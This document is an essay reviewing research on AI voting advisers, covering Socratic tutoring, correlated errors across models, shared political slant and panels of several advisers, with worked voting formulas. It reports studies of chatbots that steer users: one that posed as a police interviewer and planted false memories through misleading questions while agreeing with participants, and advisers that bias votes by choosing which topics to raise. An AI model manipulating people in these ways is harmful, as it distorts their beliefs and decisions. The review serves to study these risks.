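*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that having an answer available can discourage people from admitting ignorance. The study used six film questions that were hard for people and likely to make a chatbot invent an answer. Because the comparison group had no adviser, the study shows the effect of access to answers, but not the effect of an adviser that discusses the question and declines to settle it. People might behave differently with that kind of adviser.

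To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same evidence and questions but tell only half of them the conclusion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a survey of research on how people respond to AI errors, lists an experiment with a similar format. In one condition, a model's advice on logic problems and numerical estimates implied the answer without stating it. For the tram, an adviser could give every resident the costs and passenger forecasts but tell only half of them which option offers better value. A week later, researchers could ask both groups to justify their votes.

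The adviser also has to keep to asking questions. In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), judges graded ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on their use of the Socratic method, including whether they asked only questions and whether they gave away the solution. All three models opened with a question as instructed, but they differed significantly in how well they promoted critical thinking. The same Socratic instructions may therefore work differently in different models. The judges graded only the teaching, so the results don't show how much a student would have learned.

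### A chatbot that tutored people on political news

The chatbot in *Learning Through Dialogue*, which ran on Meta's Llama 3.1, combined all three features. In the United States and India, 152 people had 397 conversations with it about parties' policies on issues such as crime, unemployment and air quality. Participants first took a knowledge test, which committed them to answers. They then discussed news articles with the chatbot and took the test again. The researchers wanted the chatbot to guide participants through the evidence without supplying final answers.

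The Socratic chatbot also did a lot of explaining. Its instructions told it to explain each concept and why it mattered, then ask two open-ended questions, and it wrote about seven words for every word a participant wrote. The researchers had also given it the test questions, so its explanations could cover what participants needed to know to answer them. Many of those questions tested recall of the news, such as which environmental groups had ties to President Biden's policies, and hardly required participants to weigh reasons.

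No participants talked with a chatbot that answered directly, so the study cannot show whether tutoring works better than direct answers. When the chatbot spent more of the conversation explaining, participants' confidence rose more, but their knowledge did not clearly rise more. Explanation was significantly related to knowledge only through how actively participants reasoned in their messages, which the researchers measured by counting words that express causes, doubts and distinctions. The paper describes explanation as contributing to learning in this way, but the reported effect is negative, which would mean that more explanation went with less learning.

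People may value a chatbot's questions whether or not they learn from them. Zhu and colleagues interviewed Germans about their voting advice chatbot. Some said its counterarguments had made them more open-minded, but it more often reinforced people's opinions.

### Voters with less time or knowledge

Answering questions takes effort, so the people who most need help may benefit least. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, people with high political efficacy (confidence in their ability to understand and take part in politics) gained more knowledge when their conversations were longer. Length made no clear difference among people with low efficacy or people whose messages showed little reflection.

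Buçinca and colleagues looked for a similar gap by measuring how much participants enjoyed demanding thought. The results depended on the measure of success. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped both groups find the ingredient to replace:

| Correct when the AI was wrong | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to replace, people who enjoy demanding thought | 8% | 29% |
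| Ingredient to replace, other people | 9% | 26% |
| Ingredient and best replacement, people who enjoy demanding thought | 2% | 11% |
| Ingredient and best replacement, other people | 3% | 6% |

On the full task, only people who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the other participants rated both about the same. When the AI was wrong, people generally did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which could affect whether voters would choose such an adviser.

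Time is another obstacle. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), the experiment in which Americans argued about politics with GPT-5.1, the median conversation lasted 16.3 minutes. At that pace, a voter would need nearly three hours to discuss ten ballot measures. Participants who used the chatbot also reported more mental effort, rating it 7.02 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.41 for those who worked without AI.

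An adviser could reduce the burden by explaining the basics first, since someone who has never heard of the tram cannot usefully say which forecast she believes. It could also save its questions for the decisions where they matter most, as Buçinca and colleagues recommend for forcing designs. It might ask one question when a voter's reason seems to conflict with her choice and none when she only wants to confirm a fact. Nobody has shown that these steps would close the gap, and the second would require the adviser to judge correctly who needs a question.

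### Steering by questions

Questions can plant false information. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime. Some of them then talked with a chatbot that posed as a police interviewer and asked them questions, five of which were misleading. A misleading question might ask about the robbers' car when they had come on foot. The chatbot also agreed with people's answers. People who talked with it formed more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control group. The chatbot's agreement probably contributed, so the questions alone may have a smaller effect.

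An adviser can build a false claim into a question in the same way, even though political opinions differ from memories of a crime. For example, "How will you afford the tax increase for the tram?" implies that taxes will rise to pay for the tram. An auditor can catch this by listing the claims each question implies and checking them.

Bias in the choice of topics is harder to catch. Suppose, as before, that 60% of residents support the tram at first and one supporter in five would turn against it over the closed shopping street. Suppose also that one opponent in four would turn in favour after thinking about the districts that have few buses. If everyone uses the same adviser, the result depends on what it asks:

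| Topics the adviser raises | Support for the tram |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60% |
| The closed street | 48% |
| The districts with few buses | 70% |
| Both | 58% |

In all four cases, residents could explain their votes with reasons they had weighed, so they might pass tests of personal independence. Yet if the adviser raises only the closed street, residents vote down a tram they would have approved if they had considered both topics.

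The developer could pick one of the two topics at random for each resident. Support would be about 59%, close to the result when everyone considers both. That would protect the outcome of the vote, but each resident would be asked about only half of what mattered to the decision. Asking everyone about both topics better protects each resident's independence, but if the developer's list omits a topic, nobody in the city will be asked about it. Publishing the list would let the tram's supporters and opponents object before the vote.

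### Withholding what the adviser knows

If a voter asks what the tram would cost and the adviser has a reliable figure, making her guess wastes her time and treats her like a pupil. She may also go on believing a wrong guess. Defenders of Socratic modes can reply that the adviser should answer factual questions directly and ask about the reasons and priorities that only she can supply.

People can also learn from being told the answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast an AI's reasoning with what a person would probably have thought. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without making decisions less accurate. For the tram, the adviser could say, "Many people expect the new line to replace the night buses, but the plan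 keeps them."

However, facts and verdicts are not always easy to separate. Suppose the resident cares only about reducing traffic, and good evidence shows that the buses would reduce it more. "Vote against the tram" then follows from her own goal, and an adviser that refuses to say so withholds something useful. It could first ask which way she leans and why, then answer if she still wants to know. She would have to think before seeing the advice, as in Buçinca and colleagues' decide-first design, without the adviser hiding anything from her. But any error in the traffic evidence would mislead all the voters who followed its verdict.

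## Would using different AI models make voters' errors independent?

When everyone who wants a verdict on the tram asks the same adviser, a mistake in its traffic evidence misleads them all. If they used several models from different companies, one model's mistake would mislead only its own users, and the rest of the electorate could outvote them. Each voter would still consult one adviser and might still copy its answer, so using different models can protect only statistical independence. How well this works depends on how many people use each model and how often different models make the same mistake.

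### A formula for voters who follow different models

Suppose that every voter does exactly what her adviser recommends, that each model gives all its users the same recommendation, and that all the models are equally accurate. Pick two voters at random. If they use the same model, they are right or wrong together, so their errors have a correlation of 1. If they use different models, the correlation between their errors is the correlation between the two models' errors, c. With H as the chance that the two voters use the same model, the average correlation is

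r = H + (1 − H)c,

and a large electorate casts about 1/r effective votes.

H is the sum of the squares of the models' shares of users. For five equally used models, H = 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If the models' errors are unrelated, c is 0, r is 0.2 and the electorate casts five effective votes, one for each model. If c is 0.6, r is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, and the electorate casts about 1.5 effective votes. Adding more models would lower H but not c, so the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/c, which is about 1.7 when c is 0.6.

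Real market shares are far from equal. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports that, in the company's own panel of chatbot users, 70% to 85% of those asking about US parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT, with Gemini second. The panel may not represent all voters, but the table shows how much such a concentration would matter.

| Shares of users | Effective votes, c = 0 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 |
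|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75%, 15%, 5%, 3%, 2% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 10% | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Five equal shares | 5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Fifty equal shares | 50 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

### What spreading voters would do for the majority

These discouraging numbers assume that everybody follows an adviser. In the earlier example, only 200 of the 1,001 voters did, and the majority was right 80% of the time because those 200 could overturn the result whenever their adviser was wrong. Suppose the 200 now use five models, each still right 80% of the time. In the last column, all five models give the same answer on 40% of questions and err independently on the rest, so c is 0.4.

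| Shares of the 200 followers | Majority right, c = 0 | Majority right, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 80% | 80% |
| 75%, 15%, 5%, 3%, 2% | 83% | 82% |
| 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 10% | 97% | 90% |
| Five equal shares | 99% | 91% |

With equal shares, each model has 40 followers, and the majority is usually still right even if three of the five models are wrong. With a 75% share, the leading model has 150 followers, well over the limit of 91, and votes from the other models' followers can rarely offset its errors. Spreading voters across models can therefore help a great deal even if the models' errors are fairly similar, as long as no single model has too many followers.

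### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. In one set of results, covering 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In another set, covering 349 models and usually offering more answers to choose from, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

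The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err. It is not a value of c, which depends on how often they err together. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so two people who both erred would probably agree more often than chance too.

In a further test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The gaps between each model's ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65 across models. This is closer to c, but the human's own mistakes could inflate it. If the human rated a good applicant too low, every reasonably accurate model would appear to rate that applicant too high.

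Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of these rejections may have been correct, but the result shows that different models can reject the same people.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured c more directly. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the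 time if the models had erred independently.

Kohli found correlations of 0.33 and 0.35 on two similar language tasks and 0.44 on a task that involved choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation on the main task. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Two models from one company had an average correlation of about 0.44, while Claude and Gemini, from rival companies, had a correlation of 0.60.

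Ambiguous sentences explain part of this, because people disagree about them too. Kohli estimates that a panel of people would provide four to six effective votes, about twice as many as the models but still far fewer than full independence would give.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) gave 28 models questions closer to what a voter might ask. The tasks were judging whether evidence supported a claim, judging whether an answer was true or a popular misconception, and checking mathematical solutions and computer code. Li and Hai assume that each model gives every case an underlying score and errs when the score crosses a threshold. Across models from different families, they report an average correlation of about 0.6 between these scores, which is called the "latent" correlation. For models that are wrong a fifth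 of the time, this corresponds to a correlation between errors of about 0.37, close to Kohli's result.

By Li and Hai's formula, a majority vote among an unlimited number of models with 80% accuracy and this much correlation would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single model. They also ran the same model repeatedly and found a median latent correlation of 1, which supports assuming that people who use the same model make the same errors.

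### How far these results apply to elections

None of these experiments tested voting advice. The models mostly worked from the text they were given or from what they had learned in training, whereas a chatbot can search the web for a candidate's latest statements. Searching could make models' errors more varied if the models find different pages, or more similar if they find the same ones.

Some evidence from the 2026 midterms suggests that factual errors vary more between chatbots than the laboratory results imply. According to NPR, the audit by Innovating for the Public Good found that which of the seven services gave an answer mattered more for its accuracy than what the question was about. Two of the services, Claude and Copilot, made about three in four of the clear errors, so if all seven received the same questions, the other five must have avoided most of those errors. Spreading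 voters across all seven would have limited how many saw them. But the interim results do not give a value of c, and the errors that several services shared may have been the most damaging.

Different models can also get their information from the same supplier. Prem and Kshirsagar report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refer voters to Democracy Works, so a wrong deadline in its data could mislead users of all three companies' chatbots. Even so, giving each chatbot its own source makes more sense for disputed evidence than for deadlines.

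### Do models share a political slant?

If many models share a political slant, spreading voters among them will not stop that slant from moving opinion in one direction, even on questions of value that have no correct answer.

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested for such a slant by asking models for help with writing. They collected 212 political issues and 3,916 forms of request, such as asking for an essay or a poem, from real conversations with chatbots. They combined these into about 2.5 million prompts with neutral, positive or negative wording and tested eight models from four families on a large sample of them. Another language model then classified each text as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. When the wording was neutral, each model took a single stance in at least half its texts on more than 70% of the issues.

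The models' stances were also very similar. On a scale from 0 (identical patterns of stances) to 1 (completely different patterns), no two models were more than 0.02 apart on average. This scale makes moderate differences look small. For example, a model that wrote favourably half the time and one that did so 65% of the time would be only about 0.017 apart. Even so, few issues clearly divided the models. A later version of the study, *IssueBench* (2026), extended the test to ten models and again found very similar biases.

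Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters on 20 issues. The models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of them. They sometimes went further than either party's voters. For example, Democratic voters were almost evenly split on the death penalty, while all the models consistently opposed it. The 20 issues may not represent US politics as a whole, and the models' answers may have a different slant when people ask how to vote than when they ask for a poem about capitalism.

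Brookings used two political quizzes to test five mainstream chatbots and two built by conservative companies. The mainstream ones leaned left when they answered, though Gemini and the newer of two Claude models repeatedly refused to answer. Grok had moved right on one quiz, but the other placed it among "establishment liberals". Quizzes force a model to choose between fixed answers, which real users seldom ask it to do.

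Later tests suggest that the slant varies more in strength than in direction. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 Washington Post investigation of six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek's model did so in 70%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7%, because it presented both sides in nearly all its answers. None of the six leaned right overall. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in longer role-played conversations and found that Grok leaned right and the other seven leaned left.

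Models with a similar slant could still affect voters differently, but in the comparison with deliberative polls, the researchers could not tell the six models' effects on opinions apart.

### Why models resemble one another

Developers train their models on much of the same text. Brookings says Reddit and Wikipedia supply a large part of it, so mistakes and emphases common on those sites can enter every company's model. Developers also use similar methods and aim for similar qualities. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which training models to be truthful tended to make them lean left. Competing developers might therefore give their models the same political slant without intending to.

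A model trained on another model's output can also pick up its mistakes. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have trained Grok on the same data as its rivals, or even on their output, which would explain why Grok often gives left-leaning answers despite its owner's politics. Mistakes can spread through web search too, when a chatbot cites a voter guide that another AI system wrote.

Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company, shared an underlying design or were similar in size. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. One likely reason is that good models no longer make careless mistakes, so they fail mainly on questions where the available evidence misleads them all. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven companies, the panel's effective number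 of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

The similarity extends beyond questions with right answers. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's responses do. Kohli cites similar results for open-ended requests, under the name "artificial hivemind". If the same holds for politics, voters who ask different chatbots why they should support a tram may all get the same few reasons.

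### What might set models apart

A government or a group of universities could use public money to train a model on different material, such as parliamentary records, local archives and official statistics. Changing only the owner would probably not be enough, because OLMo 2, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, took nearly the same stances in IssueBench as the companies' models.

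The clearest exception in that study was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It was often neutral about internet restrictions in China, which the other models criticised, and mostly favourable about China's political system. Röttger and colleagues think the context in which developers work may explain this. If so, a public model could differ from the others because it repeats its government's views, so its developers would need the kind of protection from ministers that good public broadcasters have.

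A public model might also be less accurate than commercial ones. Suppose everyone follows one of five equally used models. If each model is right 80% of the time and c is 0.4, the majority is right about 88% of the time, assuming the same pattern of shared errors as before. If the five models instead had unrelated errors but were right only 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. Independence is worth some loss of accuracy, but not a drop from 80% to 70%.

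The sources a model uses seem to strongly influence its answers about candidates. In Tapan Parikh's test of nearly 500 midterm races, OpenAI's model and Grok chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of them, according to IBTimes UK. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, while OpenAI's model drew heavily on Wikipedia and news organisations.

UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that Parikh then switched off web search for a sample of 30 races. OpenAI's model still chose the Democrat in 24. Grok made no choice in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three, so its preference for Republicans seems to have come largely from what it looked up. However, the sample was small, and xAI adds about 1,240 tokens (fragments of words) of hidden text to each request, which may also have affected Grok's choices.

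Brookings' results for Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, show that changing a chatbot's sources does not necessarily change its political leaning. Truth Search cited only a handful of conservative outlets but still scored left of centre on both quizzes. The sources it cited often had little to do with the question, so its answers may have come from the underlying model. Different sources probably matter most when a chatbot has to look something up.

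AI companies can quickly change the sources their models use. CITP Blog reports that ChatGPT cited Democracy Works in most of its answers to requests for voting advice before the midterms, but in none a week after them. Companies can therefore introduce separate sources more easily than separately trained models, but they can also stop using them more easily.

**Rules on defaults and switching.** A default is the adviser that a phone, browser or search page opens unless the user picks another. Regulators could require companies to offer a choice instead, and to let people transfer their saved conversations when they switch. These rules would change H but not c. In the example of 1,001 voters, reducing the leading model's share from 75% to 40% would raise the majority's accuracy from 82% to 90%, even with c at 0.4. A choice screen may achieve much less if most people keep picking the name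 they know.

Regulators would also have to find out which model each product uses. Truth Search runs on technology from the AI company Perplexity, so someone who switches from one to the other may still get errors from the same source. When calculating H, regulators should count everyone who relies on the same underlying model as users of one adviser.

### Would politically branded models make things worse?

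The easiest way to make a model politically distinctive is to train it further on partisan material. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) notes that developers can do this fairly cheaply for any political direction. He warns that society may lose some variety of views if all models share a slant, and that if their slants differ, people may choose models that confirm what they already believe and become more polarised.

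The formula for r does not show which risk is greater. Suppose half the voters follow a left-wing model and half follow a right-wing one that always gives the opposite verdict. H is 0.5 and c is −1, so r is 0 and the effective number of votes is infinite. Yet every vote ends in a tie, so the votes carry no information.

A few independent voters could still make the majority in such an electorate likely to be right. If 900 of the 1,001 voters follow the two models, 450 each, and the other 101 decide alone and are each right 55% of the time, the followers' votes cancel out and the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if one model has 460 followers and the other 440, the majority is almost always right when the larger group's model is right and only about 16% of the time when it is wrong. Partisan errors cancel only while the two sides are nearly equal in number, which the design does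 not ensure.

Branded models may also damage personal independence, because each side hears its own arguments with fewer objections. Defenders of these models can reply that citizens have always read partisan newspapers, and that an open slant is easier to allow for than a hidden one. In the experiment with warnings about ChatGPT's bias, people who read that it was biased against their party were harder to persuade, which partly supports this reply. But a conservative who distrusts a left-wing chatbot may still accept whatever a conservative one tells her.

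A model's owner can also change its answers overnight. In July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. According to Brookings, Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead. Everyone who asked it could get the new answer, whether or not they knew Musk had objected to the old one.

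A chatbot's brand has so far been a poor guide to its politics. Gab, a right-wing social network, offers a chatbot called Arya, which gave conservative answers to almost every question in Brookings' test. It also gave different answers to the same question 42.5% of the time. In the Washington Post's later test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The versions and questions may have differed, but a conservative who switched to Arya could not be sure of getting a different slant.

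She could be even less sure that the models would give her different facts. Further training on partisan material may change a model's opinions without changing its mistakes about budgets or forecasts. Two branded advisers might then argue opposite sides of the tram vote using the same wrong construction cost. Researchers cannot detect this with political quizzes, because the questions have no correct answers. They would have to ask both models the same factual questions and compare their errors.

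## Does it help to show where AI models disagree?

An interface could put several AI advisers' answers to the same question side by side so that a voter could compare them herself. This adviser panel could expose a wrong figure for construction costs that she would never have questioned in a single chatbot's answer. It could also make her more confident in a mistake that all the models share.

### Disagreement, uncertainty and values

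Suppose a resident asks five models what the tram will cost and gets four answers of €200 million and one of €400 million. The models disagree about a fact, so at least one of them is wrong, and she can check their sources to find out which.

A single model can also report its own uncertainty. It might estimate that the tram will carry between 8,000 and 20,000 passengers a day, with the range so wide because nobody knows how many drivers will switch. If all five models gave that range, they would agree completely, but she still wouldn't know how many passengers to expect.

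The models might also use the same figures and forecasts but give different answers on whether the city should go into debt for a tram. More evidence would not settle this, because the answer depends on how much weight she gives to future debt and to better transport. Counting the models on each side would not show her what she ought to value.

A line such as "three of five models recommend voting yes" could reflect any of these, and she would need to respond differently to each.

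### Why good advisers still split

Disagreement about facts is common even among excellent advisers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply Condorcet's premises to a panel of K independent advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. They define a visible split as at least two advisers on each side, since a lone dissenter may simply have made an error. The probability of a split is

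1 − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p) − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q).

The formula subtracts from 1 the chance that at most one adviser is wrong and the chance that at most one is right. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, all 20 agree on about 12% of questions and exactly one dissents on another 27%. The user sees a split on the remaining 61%, even though the majority is right on more than 99.999% of all questions.

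| Accuracy of each adviser | Majority right, 5 advisers | Visible split, 5 advisers | Majority right, 20 advisers | Visible split, 20 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68% | 58% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 44% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 26% | 99.8% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 8% | over 99.999% | 61% |

Adding advisers makes both a correct majority and a visible split more likely, but the split approaches certainty faster only if the advisers' accuracy is below 0.8. For K advisers with accuracy p and error rate q, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^K, and the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like p^K. The two rates are equal when 4q = p, or p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, a split eventually becomes at least as likely as a correct majority, first with 6 advisers at an accuracy of 0.6, 14 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.75. At 0.8 or above, this never happens.

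Nothing changes for the user at 0.8, because a majority can be right and divided at the same time. Sasahara and colleagues offer the boundary as a reference point for experiments on how to present panels. A voter would get more use from the margin. If the majority leads by d votes, its chance of being right is

1 / (1 + (q/p)^d).

When 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. With five such advisers, a unanimous verdict is right almost 99% of the time, a 4 to 1 majority about 93%, and a 3 to 2 majority 70%, the same as a single adviser.

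Voters cannot tell from a split among advisers that a question is one of the hard ones, where misleading evidence leaves each adviser right only 40% of the time. On hard questions, the advisers divide in the same proportions as when each is right 60% of the time, but the majority is usually wrong.

### Unanimous and wrong

Models that share errors split less often. If five advisers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they are unanimous on a third of questions, and about one in a thousand of their unanimous verdicts is wrong. If instead, as before, they give the same answer on 40% of questions and err independently on the rest (a correlation of 0.4), they are unanimous on 60% of questions, and 13% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. Three-to-two splits fall from 26% of questions to 15%, so the panel looks more dependable than an independent one, although its majority is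 wrong about twice as often.

Auditors could use a comparison suggested by Sasahara and colleagues, between how often a panel of models disagrees and how often it would disagree if the models made errors independently. If it disagrees less often than that, this is evidence of shared errors, once auditors have allowed for easy questions and for differences in accuracy between the models.

Voters have no such baseline, and people tend to overrate agreement between related sources, which economists call correlation neglect. In Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), people treated correlated information as independent and so counted some of it twice. Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026), in which both individuals and small groups often made this mistake with potentially misleading evidence. A resident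 who reads the same council estimate in four chatbots' answers may treat it as four separate estimates.

### How people used a panel of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied panels of AI advisers in an experiment with 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. In the main study, 260 of them each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They first answered alone and were right about 64% of the time. Then they read predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AI advisers and gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%), and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

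Tsuchiya and Baba measured reliance in several ways, treating the panel's majority as its advice:

- The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice.
- The switch fraction is how often participants who first disagreed with the advice changed their answer to match it.
- Relative positive AI reliance is how often participants who were wrong at first switched to correct advice.
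- Relative positive self-reliance is how often participants who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong.

The agreement fraction alone says little, because a participant can agree with the panel without having been influenced by it.

Three advisers improved accuracy over one on two of the tasks, for example from 70.6% to 73.7% on incomes. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one on any task. Panel size also had little effect on how often people switched, but the division of votes within the panel was closely related to it. With five advisers, the switch fractions were:

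| Vote within the panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

On the reoffending and dating tasks, participants switched their answers significantly less often when one of the five models dissented than when all five agreed. The difference was not significant on the income task. On every task, participants' accuracy improved after they saw a 4–1 vote, but not significantly after a 3–2 vote. Tsuchiya and Baba think wide disagreement confused people. But some of the hesitation was sensible, because a 3–2 majority among independent advisers would have been no more likely to be right than a single adviser.

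The results for three advisers show what people gained and lost when the panel was divided:

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice, 3–0 | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to correct advice, 2–1 | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept own correct answer, 3–0 | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept own correct answer, 2–1 | 60% | 75% | 65% |

When the panel was unanimous and wrong, most participants who had been right gave up their answer. They were much better at resisting wrong advice from a divided panel, but they also rejected more of its good advice. Confidence rose after a unanimous verdict and fell after a 2–1 vote. Some participants described social pressure, including one who wrote that when the advisers formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along."

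The experiment does not prove that seeing a dissenter caused people to resist. The researchers randomly assigned the number of advisers, but not whether the advisers disagreed, which depended on how the models happened to judge each case. People may have switched less on the cases where the models differed because those profiles were harder to read.

In a second study, the remaining 88 participants used three advisers with human names, photographs and a conversational tone. This made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

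### When many voters consult the same panel

A panel combines models for one voter, but if everyone sees the same panel, its majority again acts as a single shared adviser. In the earlier example, 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time alone, and 200 of them consult AI advisers that are right 80% of the time. In the last row of the table, these 200 follow the panel as often as people did on the income task: 88% of the time when it is unanimous, 74% when it votes 4–1 and 30% when it votes 3–2. When they don't follow it, they decide alone.

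| How the 200 use AI advisers | Majority right, independent models | Majority right, correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| All follow one model | 80% | 80% |
| Each follows one of five models, in equal numbers | 99% | 91% |
| All follow the majority of the same five models | 94% | 89% |
| All see the five models' votes and follow less when they split | 99% | 91% |

A shared panel of five models is better than a single model but worse than dividing voters among the five, unless people hold back when the panel splits. Holding back works well with independent models because nearly nine in ten of the panel's wrong verdicts come from a 3–2 vote, but with correlated models about 70% of the wrong verdicts are unanimous, so voters get no warning of them. These figures also depend on the assumption that people would treat voting advice like advice about strangers' incomes.

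### Agreement persuades and conflict goes unused

To isolate the effect of a display, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others, on the same questions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) did this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from its photographs, once from its technical details, and once from both. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the other two.

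The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust the combined verdict more.

| | Partial verdicts hidden | Partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice, partial verdicts agree | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice, partial verdicts agree | 37.5% | 25.0% |
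| Followed correct advice, partial verdicts conflict | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice, partial verdicts conflict | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants followed the advice more when they saw two verdicts agree, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing the verdicts conflict had no effect. Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants may have treated the agreeing verdicts as separate confirmations, although both came from one model. They cite earlier research in which people did this even after researchers told them to count only independent support.

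The participants were reasonable to ignore the conflict here, because it did not predict errors. People might learn to use conflict between models when it does predict errors, but these participants never found out which of their answers were right. They also compared two readings by one model, and chatbots from separate companies might seem more independent to them. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that a bare list of verdicts will make voters more careful. Mishra and colleagues cite other research in which a disagreeing second opinion made people rely less on both good and bad advice.

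### Groups of AI agents discussing social issues

Many political questions have no correct answer, unlike predictions about incomes and car prices. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had just over 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. All the agents in a conversation took the same side, supporting the participant on one topic and opposing her on the other. Ghosh and colleagues describe this experiment in two conflicting ways.

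The number of agents mattered even though they presented the same set of arguments each time. When the agents opposed the participants, three agents moved them about half a point towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while a single agent did not. Five agents did not increase the shift, and more people rejected their arguments. When the agents took the participants' side, a group of five left people with more extreme views than a group of three. People who faced several agents also felt more pressure to agree. However, the opinion shift differed significantly on only one of the two topics.

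*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared questions of fact with questions of value. Its 127 participants, in Britain and the United States, each had four rounds of group chat with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, two agents supported the participant and one opposed. The third began with the same split, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

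On factual statements, people changed their minds fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and their confidence also rose quickly. A single opponent produced the smallest change. This comparison does not isolate the effect of disagreement among the agents, because the number of agents opposing the participant also changed. On value questions such as policy preferences, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Lee and Lee infer that people rely more on social cues when they judge what is true than when they say what they prefer.

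When agents changed sides, participants' confidence rose later but lasted, perhaps because growing agreement feels like growing evidence. Some participants instead became suspicious because nobody had told them why an agent had switched. Lee and Lee propose a short record of the reason for each change, and a notice when agents share tools, memory or sources.

### When one model says it is unsure

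Even when a voter consults only one AI adviser, it can warn her by saying that it is uncertain. Tsuchiya and Baba cite Sunnie Kim and colleagues' *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), which found that first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced excessive agreement and overreliance.

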